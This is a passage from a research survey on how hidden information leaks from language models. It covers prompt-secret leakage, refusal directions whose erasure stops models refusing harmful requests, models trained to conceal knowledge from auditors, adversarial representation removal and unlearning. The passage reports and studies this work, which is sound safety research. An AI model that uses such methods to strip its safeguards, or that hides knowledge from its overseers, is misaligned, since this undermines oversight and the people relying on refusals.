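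A secret can affect the rest of a reply as well as its numbers. Fairoze and colleagues gave models a one-digit secret and 178 real requests from chatbot users, then deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that used the general meaning of the remaining text identified Opus's secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. This is hard to reconcile with their main experiment, where replies to open-ended requests revealed almost nothing. In a third test, they gave Opus random selections of facts about an invented user and asked it to write texts such as emails. A decoder flagged 64% of the facts that had been in the prompt, including some that the email didn't discuss, and 32% of the facts that hadn't.

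### Stronger wording

If suppression causes the leak, a more forceful instruction should make it worse. Fairoze and colleagues trained each decoder on replies written under one instruction and tested it on replies written under others. For Opus, the decoder got 43% of the digits right under the original instruction, 64% under a long, formal confidentiality policy and 5% under a single line asking the model to keep the secret private. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wording hardly mattered, and the decoder got 66% to 71% of the digits right under every instruction.

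These tests used only ten secret numbers, so the exact figures are rough. Still, for Opus and GPT-5.4 the decoder did better under the formal policy, although a decoder should do worse under an instruction it wasn't trained on.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B. From a single list of numbers, they tried to identify which of four PINs the model had as its password, or whether it had none, so chance was 20%. They were right 79% of the time when they told the model only not to reveal the password. Accuracy fell to 60% when they told it not to let the password affect the numbers, 50% when they told it to act as if there were no password, and 44% when they warned it that someone would check for leaks.

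The formal policy forbids stating the number in any form, and a model can comply by avoiding anything close to it. Telling a model not to let the password affect its numbers instead requires those numbers to be independent of the password, which would stop the leak. This difference might explain the conflicting results, but the experiments also used different models and different ways of reading the output.

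### The white bear effect

An instruction to avoid something might bring it to mind. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear and found that suppressing a thought can make it more persistent.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models for this effect. They gave each model an instruction like "do not mention X", added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of X. In several models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text, while GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such difference. But a word that has just appeared in a prompt is often more likely even if it isn't forbidden. The comparison prompts omitted both the instruction and the word, so the experiment can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the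 effect of mentioning it.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compares prompts that ask for a concept, forbid it or leave it out. One prompt asks for a description of an arctic environment. Other versions add that the model should include a white bear, should not mention a white bear, or should not mention flowers. Another forbids the concept but describes it ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions") instead of naming it.

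They trained probes to detect each concept in the internal states of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For Llama, the average probe score was 0.77 when the prompt asked for the concept, 0.55 when it described the concept and forbade it, and 0.14 when it left the concept out. The scores for the other two models followed the same order. In a full white bear effect, the forbidden concept would score higher than the requested one, which didn't happen consistently.

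The forbidden concept could therefore still be read from the model's internal states, just as Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe could read the first digit of the PIN from Qwen's internal states with 98% accuracy. But Ramnauth and Scassellati seem to have included the prompt when they averaged the internal states, so a high score may partly reflect the description of the concept that the model had just read. They also say they can't tell whether the model uses this information to avoid the concept.

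Ramnauth and Scassellati have weaker evidence that the concept affects the writing. They scored how close each reply was in meaning to the concept. Replies from models told to avoid it scored 0.285, slightly above the 0.273 for replies with no such instruction, and they take this as a sign of leakage. But replies from models told to avoid something unrelated, such as flowers, scored 0.297, so by that comparison the instruction to avoid the concept moved replies away from it.

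Even that difference is doubtful. Ramnauth and Scassellati dropped replies that used the word when the prompt forbade it but kept them for the other prompts, which would lower the score for forbidden concepts. This filtering probably also explains why they report that the word never appeared when it was forbidden, since 33 of those 408 replies are missing.

### Decoys

Holtzman and West told the model to focus on a decoy word instead of the secret, such as "copper" instead of "violin". For Llama, the guesser's accuracy on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, which is no better than chance, while the guesser picked out the decoy 71% of the time. For Opus and DeepSeek, accuracy on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points. Sonnet's stories didn't shift toward the decoy.

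When the guesser tried to name a word from scratch, it named the real secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. Holtzman and West conclude that a model writes toward one concept at a time. That may be right, but with so few successes, we would see no overlap about one time in five even if the two outcomes were independent.

A decoy protects the secret only if the choice of decoy doesn't depend on the secret. In this experiment every secret had a fixed decoy, so anyone who had the list of pairs and recognized copper in a story could find that the secret was "violin". Drawing a new decoy at random for each reply would prevent this, but a reader with many replies could still look for an influence that stayed the same across them.

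### Making the output independent of the secret

Jiang, Jin and He (*PromptKeeper*, 2024) define zero leakage as zero mutual information between the system prompt and the reply. They note that the only way to guarantee this is to withhold the prompt from the model, which makes the prompt useless. Their method checks each reply for signs of the prompt and intervenes only when it finds them.

Refusing to answer at that point would leak information. An attacker could guess the hidden prompt and ask the model to repeat the guess. If the guess were right, the reply would contain the hidden prompt, the check would block it, and the refusal would confirm the guess. PromptKeeper instead generates a new reply from a harmless dummy prompt, so the attacker sees an ordinary answer whether or not the guess is right.

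PromptKeeper may not stop leaks that build up over many replies, because it checks one reply at a time. In a trial with 12 PINs, Bhardwaj and colleagues identified none from three or fewer lists, but half from 20. Each list might pass PromptKeeper's check on its own. The researchers also added random noise to the logits of number tokens as Qwen wrote. Exact recoveries fell from four of six PINs to one with moderate noise and none with more, but the runs with noise also stored the model's weights less precisely, which may explain part of the drop.

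Limiting what a model can write also hides the secret, as the stock jokes did. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10, Qwen wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN, and their accuracy at guessing the PIN fell to chance. This method is of little use to a company whose users want varied replies.

The same trade-off affects *agents*, models that can use tools such as email and web search. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) considers a rule under which nothing an outsider can see may depend on secret data. In practice, an agent that had read anything private could no longer use any tool with publicly visible results, which the paper describes as too restrictive. It instead uses a weaker rule that blocks direct copying of secret data, even though an observer may still learn a little from which tools the agent chooses.

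Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping secrets away from the model that writes the visible reply. This is often possible for a PIN, because ordinary software can insert it where it's needed without showing it to the model. The approach doesn't work for the financial assistant, which has to be told that the company is short of capital so that it can avoid the subject.

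## What refusal training leaves in the model

The financial assistant in the previous section had an instruction in its prompt to avoid a subject. Refusal training builds that kind of avoidance into the weights. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler et al., 2025) describes this training for Tulu-3-8B, whose training data is public. Tulu-3-8B was trained first on example conversations and then, through DPO, on pairs of replies. The safety examples covered 36 topics, including fraud, misinformation and questions about the model's own preferences.

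In both steps, the loss falls when a refusal becomes more likely, whether or not the model could still give the answer. Training may need to change little more than the first few words, because once a reply starts with "I can't help", the rest of the refusal usually follows. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

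### The refusal direction

A model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A property such as "this text is in French" often corresponds to a direction in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They averaged each model's internal states separately over 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, then took the difference.

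Erasing this direction from the models' internal states mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests and hardly changed their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked about the benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

Erasing part of an internal state can't give a model knowledge it lacked, so any real expertise in the answers must have been in the model while it was refusing. But some test requests measure willingness more than knowledge. One asks for a defamatory article about a president's heroin addiction, which takes no special knowledge to write. In a clearer example of retained knowledge, from Rager and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-70B normally declined to discuss what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 but described the student protests under other test conditions.

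### Toxic language after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that a model can also keep the ability to produce toxic language. They used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium, a small early model, to prefer clean sentence continuations to toxic ones. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Each *neuron* in such a model adds its own vector to the internal state when it is active, and some of these vectors make insults and swearwords more likely. DPO left these toxic vectors almost unchanged but made their neurons less active, because many tiny changes elsewhere shifted the internal states away from the region that activates those neurons. When Lee and colleagues made just seven of the neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

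Yang and colleagues later showed that this explanation was incomplete. In four models, including GPT-2 Medium, the drop in the toxic neurons' activity accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, about half of which pushed away from toxicity and half toward it. This changes the account of how DPO suppresses toxic language, but not the conclusion that the model can still produce it. Yang and colleagues also found the neurons' vectors nearly unchanged.

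### What later work revised

Refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that control refusal independently of each other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to write hate speech or saying that a question is incomplete. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

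Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2, each made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, such as whether the model gave a legal disclaimer or said it didn't understand. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core. So one direction can be enough to control refusal by intervening on the model, although the model's own process for refusing is more complicated.

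*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the refusal direction does not represent harmfulness, although researchers had often assumed it did. At the last token of the user's request, the model's internal states clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model then accepted it. At the end of the full prompt, after the markers that the chat software adds, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

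Zhao and colleagues asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the internal states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at no. They found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal signal of harmfulness, so a model can stop refusing a request and still represent it as harmful.

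Two later papers support this separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detected harm in its middle layers but produced the refusal mostly in later ones, along a nearly unrelated direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied OLMo-3, whose developer published versions from different stages of training. The model could tell moral content from neutral content before it learned to refuse, and safety training preserved this ability. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest equivalent in the earlier model. Reblitz-Richardson also found that refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm and not on the model's wider moral knowledge. That result is based on 42 pairs of requests, and a similar test on Llama suggested the opposite.

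*HARC* (2026) also finds two separable directions. It reports that attacks work by suppressing these directions before the model starts its reply, and it proposes fine-tuning that links the two.

### When a refusal gives something away

As an earlier section noted, a model that refuses only when the answer is yes reveals the answer by refusing. A refusal can also be informative when the link is much looser. Suppose 1% of the items people ask a model about are protected, and the model refuses on 90% of the protected items and 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 questions about different items, we would expect:

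| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Of the 288 refusals, 90 concern protected items, so one refusal raises the probability that an item is protected from 1% to 31%. An answer lowers it to 0.1%. On average, each reply removes 0.044 of the 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether an item is protected. A second refusal would raise the probability to 95% if it were independent of the first.

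A refusal of this kind reveals that an item is on the list, but not what information the model holds about it. This hardly matters for instructions on growing pathogens, which people already expect a model to refuse. But if a clinic's chatbot refuses questions about the clinic's patients and answers questions about everyone else, its refusals reveal who the patients are.

The signal disappears if the model refuses protected and ordinary questions at the same rate. If that rate is 90%, the probability that a refused question is protected stays at 1%, but the model refuses 8,910 ordinary questions instead of 198. If the rate is 2%, the model answers 98 of the 100 protected questions.

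A less demanding option is to refuse every question of a recognizable type. Suppose all 100 protected items are among 500 questions about whether a named person is a patient. Refusing all 500 means withholding 400 ordinary answers, but a refusal then reveals only the type of question, which the user already knew. The refusals must also be worded the same way. If the model gives a privacy notice for patients and says it doesn't understand for everyone else, the difference reveals who the patients are.

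### Mapping forbidden topics

Rager and colleagues used refusals to work out which topics a model avoids. Their program collected candidate topics from the model, had it write six requests about each, and counted a topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half of them. For Tulu-3-8B, the program found 30 of the 36 topics in the safety data within 1,000 prompts. Asking the model directly what it refuses to discuss found 28 with fewer prompts.

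Asking worked less well for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Only the program found its refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A version that the company Perplexity had fine-tuned to remove this censorship did answer questions on those subjects, but some refusals came back when Rager and colleagues stored its weights less precisely. Storing weights less precisely can also bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have forgotten.

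DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 96% of refusals, the reasoning stopped as soon as it started. The same happened in short answers to harmless questions and in longer answers that followed the party's official position. Missing reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a refused topic, but it can occur even when the model appears to answer normally.

### Models trained to keep a secret

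A refusal that is the same for every possible secret reveals nothing about which one the model has. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether the secret can still be recovered. They trained three kinds of model to use a fact but deny knowing it:

- One kind gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that appeared nowhere in its training data or prompt. It learned from 300 conversations containing hints and 150 examples of refusing to say the word.
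- Another answered personal questions as if the user were a woman, or in other versions a man. For example, it recommended 18 mg of iron a day for a woman and 8 mg for a man. It also learned to say that it couldn't determine the user's gender.
- The third followed instructions written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but refused to reveal them.

A smaller model then tried to guess the secret from one reply, with or without extra information. The *internal methods* gave it words or descriptions extracted from the secret-keeper's internal states. The *black-box methods* used only the secret-keeper's input and output text. Scores for the hidden instruction are ratings out of 100 for the best of five guesses, and the other scores are percentages of correct guesses.

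| Request | What the guesser used | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reply only | 42% | 24 | 52% |
| Ordinary | Reply and best internal method | 85% | 49 | 85% |
| Direct question | Reply only | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| Direct question | Reply and best internal method | 4% | 52 | 87% |
| Direct question | Best black-box method | 7% | 97 | 98% |

The guesser did no better than chance at identifying the gender from the gender model's replies alone, but the best black-box method recovered it almost every time.

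The secret-word experiment shows that methods for reading a model's internal states can miss information stored in its weights. When the model was giving hints, it had to use the word, and the best internal method raised the guesser's accuracy to 85%. When someone asked for the word directly, the model could refuse without retrieving it, and the same methods found almost no sign of it. A later section covers probes that test whether a model recognizes an answer it doesn't give.

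The table also makes the internal methods look somewhat better than they are, because it shows only the best of four for each secret. With ordinary requests, the method that worked best for gender led to worse guesses about the hidden instruction than using the reply alone. An auditor who didn't know the secret couldn't be sure which method to trust. By contrast, a single black-box method did best on all three secrets.

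In an earlier study with 20 secret words, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the same team found that another language model, given only the hints, named the word in at least one of ten attempts for 95% of the models. A secret that shapes a model's ordinary answers may be easy to infer from them, even if the model never states it.

### Detecting that a model is hiding something

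Those guessers knew what kind of secret to look for, but an auditor may not know whether there is one. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tried to detect concealment from short stories unrelated to the hidden subject. They made models conceal their knowledge of athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy unless the user gave a password. They trained some models to do this and instructed others in the prompt. A classifier then predicted whether each story came from a concealing model or the original one.

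The classifiers were right 98% of the time for trained concealers but only 63% for prompted ones, where guessing would give 50%. They failed in most cases when tested on prompted models and topics that weren't in their training data. Ten graduate students were right 70% of the time for a trained concealer and 64% for a prompted one, and often disagreed with each other.

The classifier may have succeeded with trained concealers by detecting damage from the training rather than concealment, because those models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more. Also, the supposedly honest models were probably ordinary chat models that already refused dangerous requests. Ashok and colleagues avoided dangerous topics for this reason.

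For prompted concealers, detection became harder as the models grew. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy fell as model size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifiers gave every story the same label and did no better than chance, even after training on stories from the same model. Larger classifiers didn't help. These classifiers found no usable pattern, though a different method might.

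Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at concealing knowledge, while Holtzman and West found that larger models leaked more about their secret words. Both findings can hold because the studies measure different things. Holtzman and West measured how much a story reveals to a reader about which of two candidate words the model is hiding. Ashok and colleagues measured how much it reveals about whether the model is hiding anything. A large model could write a natural story that still depends on its secret word, while a model badly trained to conceal could write one that is clumsy but gives no clue to what it is hiding.

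The instructions also differed. Holtzman and West's models had to avoid a word in every story they wrote. Ashok and colleagues' models only had to withhold facts about a subject if someone asked, so they would have had nothing to avoid in most of their stories. The readers differed as well. Holtzman and West's guesser normally got larger as the writer did, while Ashok and colleagues normally used the same small classifier throughout.

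So neither result refutes the other. A fairer comparison would use the same stories and the same reader for both tests. The reader would first say whether the model was hiding a subject, and then which of the five it was. Guessing on the second question would be right 20% of the time.

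## Training internal representations against a classifier

Refusal training mostly changes what a model writes, so a probe can often still detect the forbidden material in its internal states. A developer can instead train the model until a classifier no longer detects the target in those states. Most research on this method comes from image recognition and fairness, where the target is a property such as the race of a text's author.

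### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted to train a model on one kind of image, such as labeled synthetic pictures, and use it on another, such as unlabeled photographs. Their network has an *encoder*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and two classifiers that read the list. One names the object, and the other says whether the image is synthetic or real. The encoder's training minimizes

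loss of the object classifier − λ × loss of the synthetic-or-real classifier,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The synthetic-or-real classifier trains at the same time to lower its own loss. If it still can't separate the two kinds of image, their lists of numbers probably have similar distributions, and the object classifier should work on both.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the synthetic-or-real classifier allows both to be trained in a single run. The layer passes the encoder's output forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. Each training step therefore improves the classifier while changing the encoder to make the classifier worse.

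### Why complete failure is the wrong goal

With two equally common groups, a classifier that always gives each group a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69. A classifier that gives the correct group only 1% has a loss of 4.6. Training the encoder to raise this loss therefore favors confident mistakes over uncertainty. If the classifier never changed, the encoder would do best by making it wrong every time, and anyone could then identify every group by swapping the classifier's answers, as with Ben's test paper.

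*Domain Confused Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) warns that encoders can learn trivial solutions that flip the classifier's predictions. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem with a loss that trains the encoder on swapped labels. If both groups' representations can change, the classifier "can simply flip the sign of its prediction", and training goes back and forth.

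### Retraining the classifier and aiming for uncertainty

One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier, as Ganin and Lempitsky do. An optimal classifier never has a loss above 0.69, because it can always ignore its input and answer 50%. Against such a classifier, the encoder can raise the loss to 0.69 only by removing all the information the classifier could use. In practice, the classifier may not keep up with the encoder. In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) built a toy version with one weight per part and found that the encoder and classifier could circle the solution without reaching it.

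Another remedy is to train the encoder toward uncertainty. If D is the probability the classifier gives to one of two groups, Tzeng and colleagues describe the loss

−½·log D − ½·log(1 − D).

This loss is 0.69 when D is 50% and 2.3 when D is 1% or 99%, so an encoder can't lower it by inverting the classifier's output.

Roy and Boddeti extend this to more groups by maximizing the classifier's entropy. In their example, a classifier that gives three groups probabilities of 33%, 17% and 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 33% if the first group is correct, but only the even split shows complete uncertainty. Using photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, they trained one encoder to raise the classifier's loss and another to maximize its entropy. They then trained a new classifier on each finished encoder's output. It identified the lighting 57% of the time with the first encoder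 and 40% with the second, compared with 20% for random guessing. Both encoders still allowed 89% accuracy at recognizing the person.

The classifier still needs retraining when the encoder is trained to make it uncertain. Otherwise, the encoder could change only the features the classifier uses, and the group could still be predicted from other features.

### Subtracting a direction once or twice

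Suppose the internal states of group A all sit at +1 along a direction v, those of group B all sit at −1, and the groups are otherwise alike. If v has length 1, the component of a state h along v is the dot product v·h. We can subtract a multiple c of it:

new state = h − c(v·h)v

The old classifier in this table predicts A whenever the component is positive and guesses when it is zero. The new classifier is trained on the changed states.

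| c | Position of A | Position of B | Old classifier's accuracy | New classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 0% | 100% |

Subtracting the component once puts both groups at 0 and removes the signal. Subtracting twice the original component swaps the groups and removes nothing, although the old classifier now gets every case wrong. (Repeating the subtraction with c = 1 would do nothing, because the component is already 0.)

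*MidSteer* (2026), which studies edits to the internal states of generative models, gives a more general version using *covariance*, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Erasing a concept sets its covariance with the internal state to zero, while switching the concept reverses the sign of the covariance.

### Linear guardedness

Real internal states scatter around their group's mean, so it is less obvious when the signal is gone. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines this for linear classifiers, which compute a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in a state and add a constant. Internal states *linearly guard* a property if no linear classifier can predict it with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every *convex* loss, including the usual training loss. A loss is convex if averaging several predictions never gives a higher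 loss than the average of their separate losses.

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when all groups have the same mean state. Because the loss is convex, replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its group can't raise the expected loss. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's mean. If the means are equal, every group gets the same average prediction, so the classifier can't do better than a constant guess.

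For the converse, suppose two groups are equally common and a classifier always answers 50%. The gradient of its usual training loss with respect to its weights is a quarter of the difference between the group means. If the means differ, the gradient isn't zero, so a small step against it produces a classifier with lower loss than the constant guess.

With two groups, subtracting the component along the line between their means is enough. LEACE achieves the same result for any number of groups, with the smallest average squared change to the states. It rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the property, and undoes the rescaling. This edit can be computed directly from a formula, without retraining a classifier.

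### What equal means leave behind

Suppose every member of group B has the value 0, while three quarters of group A have the value +1 and the rest have −3. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a linear classifier trained to the lowest loss would give every case a 50% chance of belonging to either group. But anyone who measures the distance from 0 can tell which group each case belongs to.

Even a cutoff at 0.5 correctly classifies all of B and three quarters of A, or 87.5% of cases if the groups are equally common. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise warns that nonlinear classifiers may recover an erased property, and that equal means don't guarantee that every linear score has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC in this example is 0.75.

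Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tried to remove patients' sex from models that diagnose chest X-rays. New probes recovered sex with an AUC of 0.98 after ordinary training and 0.95 after gradient reversal. In a smaller trial with one training run per setting, the AUC was 0.96 both with and without LEACE. A nonlinear variant of LEACE brought linear probes close to chance, but other probes reached 0.83 to 0.91.

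Another method lowered the AUC to about 0.6 with almost no loss of diagnostic quality. A different method lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.51, but the AUC for the diagnosis fell from 0.84 to about 0.75.

The ordinary models were not trained to identify sex, yet probes could detect it in their representations because it is visible in the X-rays. A probe's AUC can therefore exceed 0.5 even when a model was never trained on the target. When a model could partly infer the target from its input, the probe's score on a retrained reference is a better baseline than 0.5.

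### New classifiers after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) that the classifier used in training can give a false impression of success. They trained small networks to judge a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and used gradient reversal to try to remove information about the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording. Each attribute had two equally common values, so chance accuracy was 50%.

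The classifier used in training ended up close to 50% accuracy. The encoder was then frozen, and a new classifier with the same design was trained on the same data. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy.

| Main task | Attribute | Without gradient reversal | With gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
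| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

By the formula for two options, gradient reversal reduced the information about race in the mention task from 0.14 to 0.05 bits per tweet. But the encoder had only learned to defeat the classifier it was trained against. On tweets neither network had seen, the new classifier did even better, recovering race in the sentiment task 59.7% of the time.

Training against five classifiers at once lowered the figure from 56.0% to 54.8%, while training against ten made the main task impossible to learn. Restarting the classifier every few passes through the data did not improve the result further. So retraining the classifier during the process does not replace training a new one at the end.

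### Less biased answers, more readable bias

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied training that acts on a model's answers instead of its internal states. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often answer yes when the sentences share all their words, even though "the dog chased the cat" doesn't imply "the cat chased the dog". To discourage this shortcut, they used a weaker model that had learned it. One of their methods gives less weight to training examples that the weaker model gets right.

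They then trained a linear probe to detect whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. They measured how many times shorter the probe makes a record of the correct labels, so a higher number means the information is easier to extract. This ratio was 1.9 before BERT learned the task, 3.2 after ordinary training and 3.6 to 4.9 after debiasing. The model that scored 4.9 was right on 74% of test sentences where the shortcut fails, compared with 39% for the ordinary model.

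In six of seven comparisons across data sets and biases, the bias tended to be easier to read from the internal representations of models that resisted it better. Each comparison covered only six to eight models, and on one data set, two debiasing methods improved the answers without making word overlap easier to read. A model may need to detect a shortcut to discount it, though the experiments didn't test this explanation.

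### Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, applied classifier-based training to unlearning in language models. They prove that a model's outputs can hide information that its internal states retain, and they measure this layer by layer, which the section on reading suppressed answers covers. Their remedy, *Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression* (PARS), minimizes

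forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average loss of the best probes,

where the forget loss is NPO, and α and β are weights the developer chooses. Each probe predicts the next token of the text to be forgotten from the internal state at one of four layers.

PARS raises the probes' loss without setting a target level of uncertainty, so it depends on retraining the probes well enough to prevent inversion. Because the probes are linear up to the final softmax, the LEACE theorem implies that even complete success against them would only make the mean internal states equal across classes, and a nonlinear probe might still recover the text. Complete success would also raise the probes' loss too far, because a model that has never seen a news article can still predict many of its words from grammar and context.

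Reisizadeh and colleagues tested PARS on TOFU's fictional authors and on news articles. The relearning rows show scores after 75 steps of further training on a small part of the removed material.

| Measure (lower means less leakage) | Before unlearning | Other methods | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: answers that imply the correct one | 26.7% | 15.6–22.4% | 13.0% |
| TOFU: the same, best of 64 sampled answers | 84.3% | 75.9–96.7% | 73.7% |
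| News: word overlap with correct answers | 63.7 | 38.7–53.4 | 40.1 |
| News: the same, after relearning | – | 49.5–57.1 | 45.3 |
| News: word-for-word recall, after relearning | – | 39.5–78.9 | 26.8 |

PARS has the best score in four of the five rows, but usually by a small margin. After relearning on TOFU, it tied with NPO at 20.4%. The paper's introduction describes "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, which is inconsistent with PARS's score of 13.0%. It also reports that PARS cut word-for-word recall after relearning by 61% compared with a method designed to resist relearning, but the scores in the paper's table (26.8 against 41.3) give a reduction of 35%.

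One result suggests that PARS severely overshoots. Reisizadeh and colleagues use a membership score based on how many standard deviations a text's least likely tokens fall below the model's average log-probability. On the removed TOFU texts, the score was −1.8 before unlearning, −3.1 to −6.3 after other methods, and −104.6 after PARS. They count a lower score as better, but they give no score for a model retrained without these texts, and it is hard to see why that model would assign them such low probabilities.

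There is limited evidence on whether a new probe still succeeds. In one example, a new probe on layer 28 recovered the correct answer, the year 2005, after three other unlearning methods but produced unrelated text after PARS. However, layer 28 was one of the four layers PARS had trained against, so this example doesn't show whether a different kind of probe, or one on another layer, would recover the answer.

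The outputs provide a further check. A model computes them from its internal states, so those states must contain at least as much information about the target as the outputs do. After PARS, sampling 64 answers per question still produced at least one correct answer for about 74% of the TOFU questions. A retrained reference might also answer some of them correctly in 64 attempts, so we can't tell how much of that 74% is remaining knowledge without its score.

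## Below-chance scores as evidence of hidden knowledge

Ben's score of zero out of 20 shows that he knows the answers, because somebody who knew nothing would almost never do that badly. Clinicians use the same reasoning in *symptom validity testing* to detect people who pretend to have an impairment.

Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a man accused of theft who answered "I do not know" to everything, including single-digit sums. Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The man chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row, which someone guessing would do less than once in a thousand attempts. To do this, he had to work out which set was worth more each time. Tsuji varied which side the correct set was on and whether it had more coins or fewer, so the man couldn't have got every answer wrong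 by always pointing left or always choosing the bigger pile.

### Origins and accuracy

*The Victoria Symptom Validity Test* (Slick, 1996) traces the method to 1965, when Grosz and Zimmerman used a three-choice test to detect blindness with a psychological cause. Other clinicians adapted it for deafness and numbness. In 1983, Pankratz adapted it for memory complaints, using two colored lights and a 15-second delay.

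Careful fakers can see through tests this easy, so later versions look harder than they are. In one, patients see a five-digit number, wait up to 15 seconds and then pick it out from a pair of numbers. The examiner warns that people with memory problems find this difficult, but healthy five-year-olds have had perfect scores.

A test's *specificity* is the share of genuine cases it clears, and its *sensitivity* is the share of fakers it catches. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that below-chance scores caught 40% to 60% of fakers in laboratory studies and cleared about 95% of genuine cases. Slick found 100% specificity but poor sensitivity. A cutoff that 5% of pure guessers would fail can still clear every real patient, because most patients remember something and score well above chance.

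How often people score below chance depends on how hard the test looks. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people with reported brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. In two of the tests, the sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores. Giving people several tests also identified more below-chance scorers than giving one.

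Clinicians still trust below-chance scores more than any other sign of faking. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls them the best determinant of *malingering*, which means faking for an outside reward such as money or avoiding a trial. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) accepts that such a score implies intent but cautions that the examiner may not know the person's motive. Likewise, a below-chance score can show that a language model's answers depend on the correct ones, but not why they do.

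### How many wrong answers it takes

The *binomial test* gives the probability, p, that somebody guessing would score as low as the test-taker did, or lower. With k options, a guesser gets at most x of n questions right with probability

p = Σ C(n, i)·(1/k)^i·(1 − 1/k)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to x,

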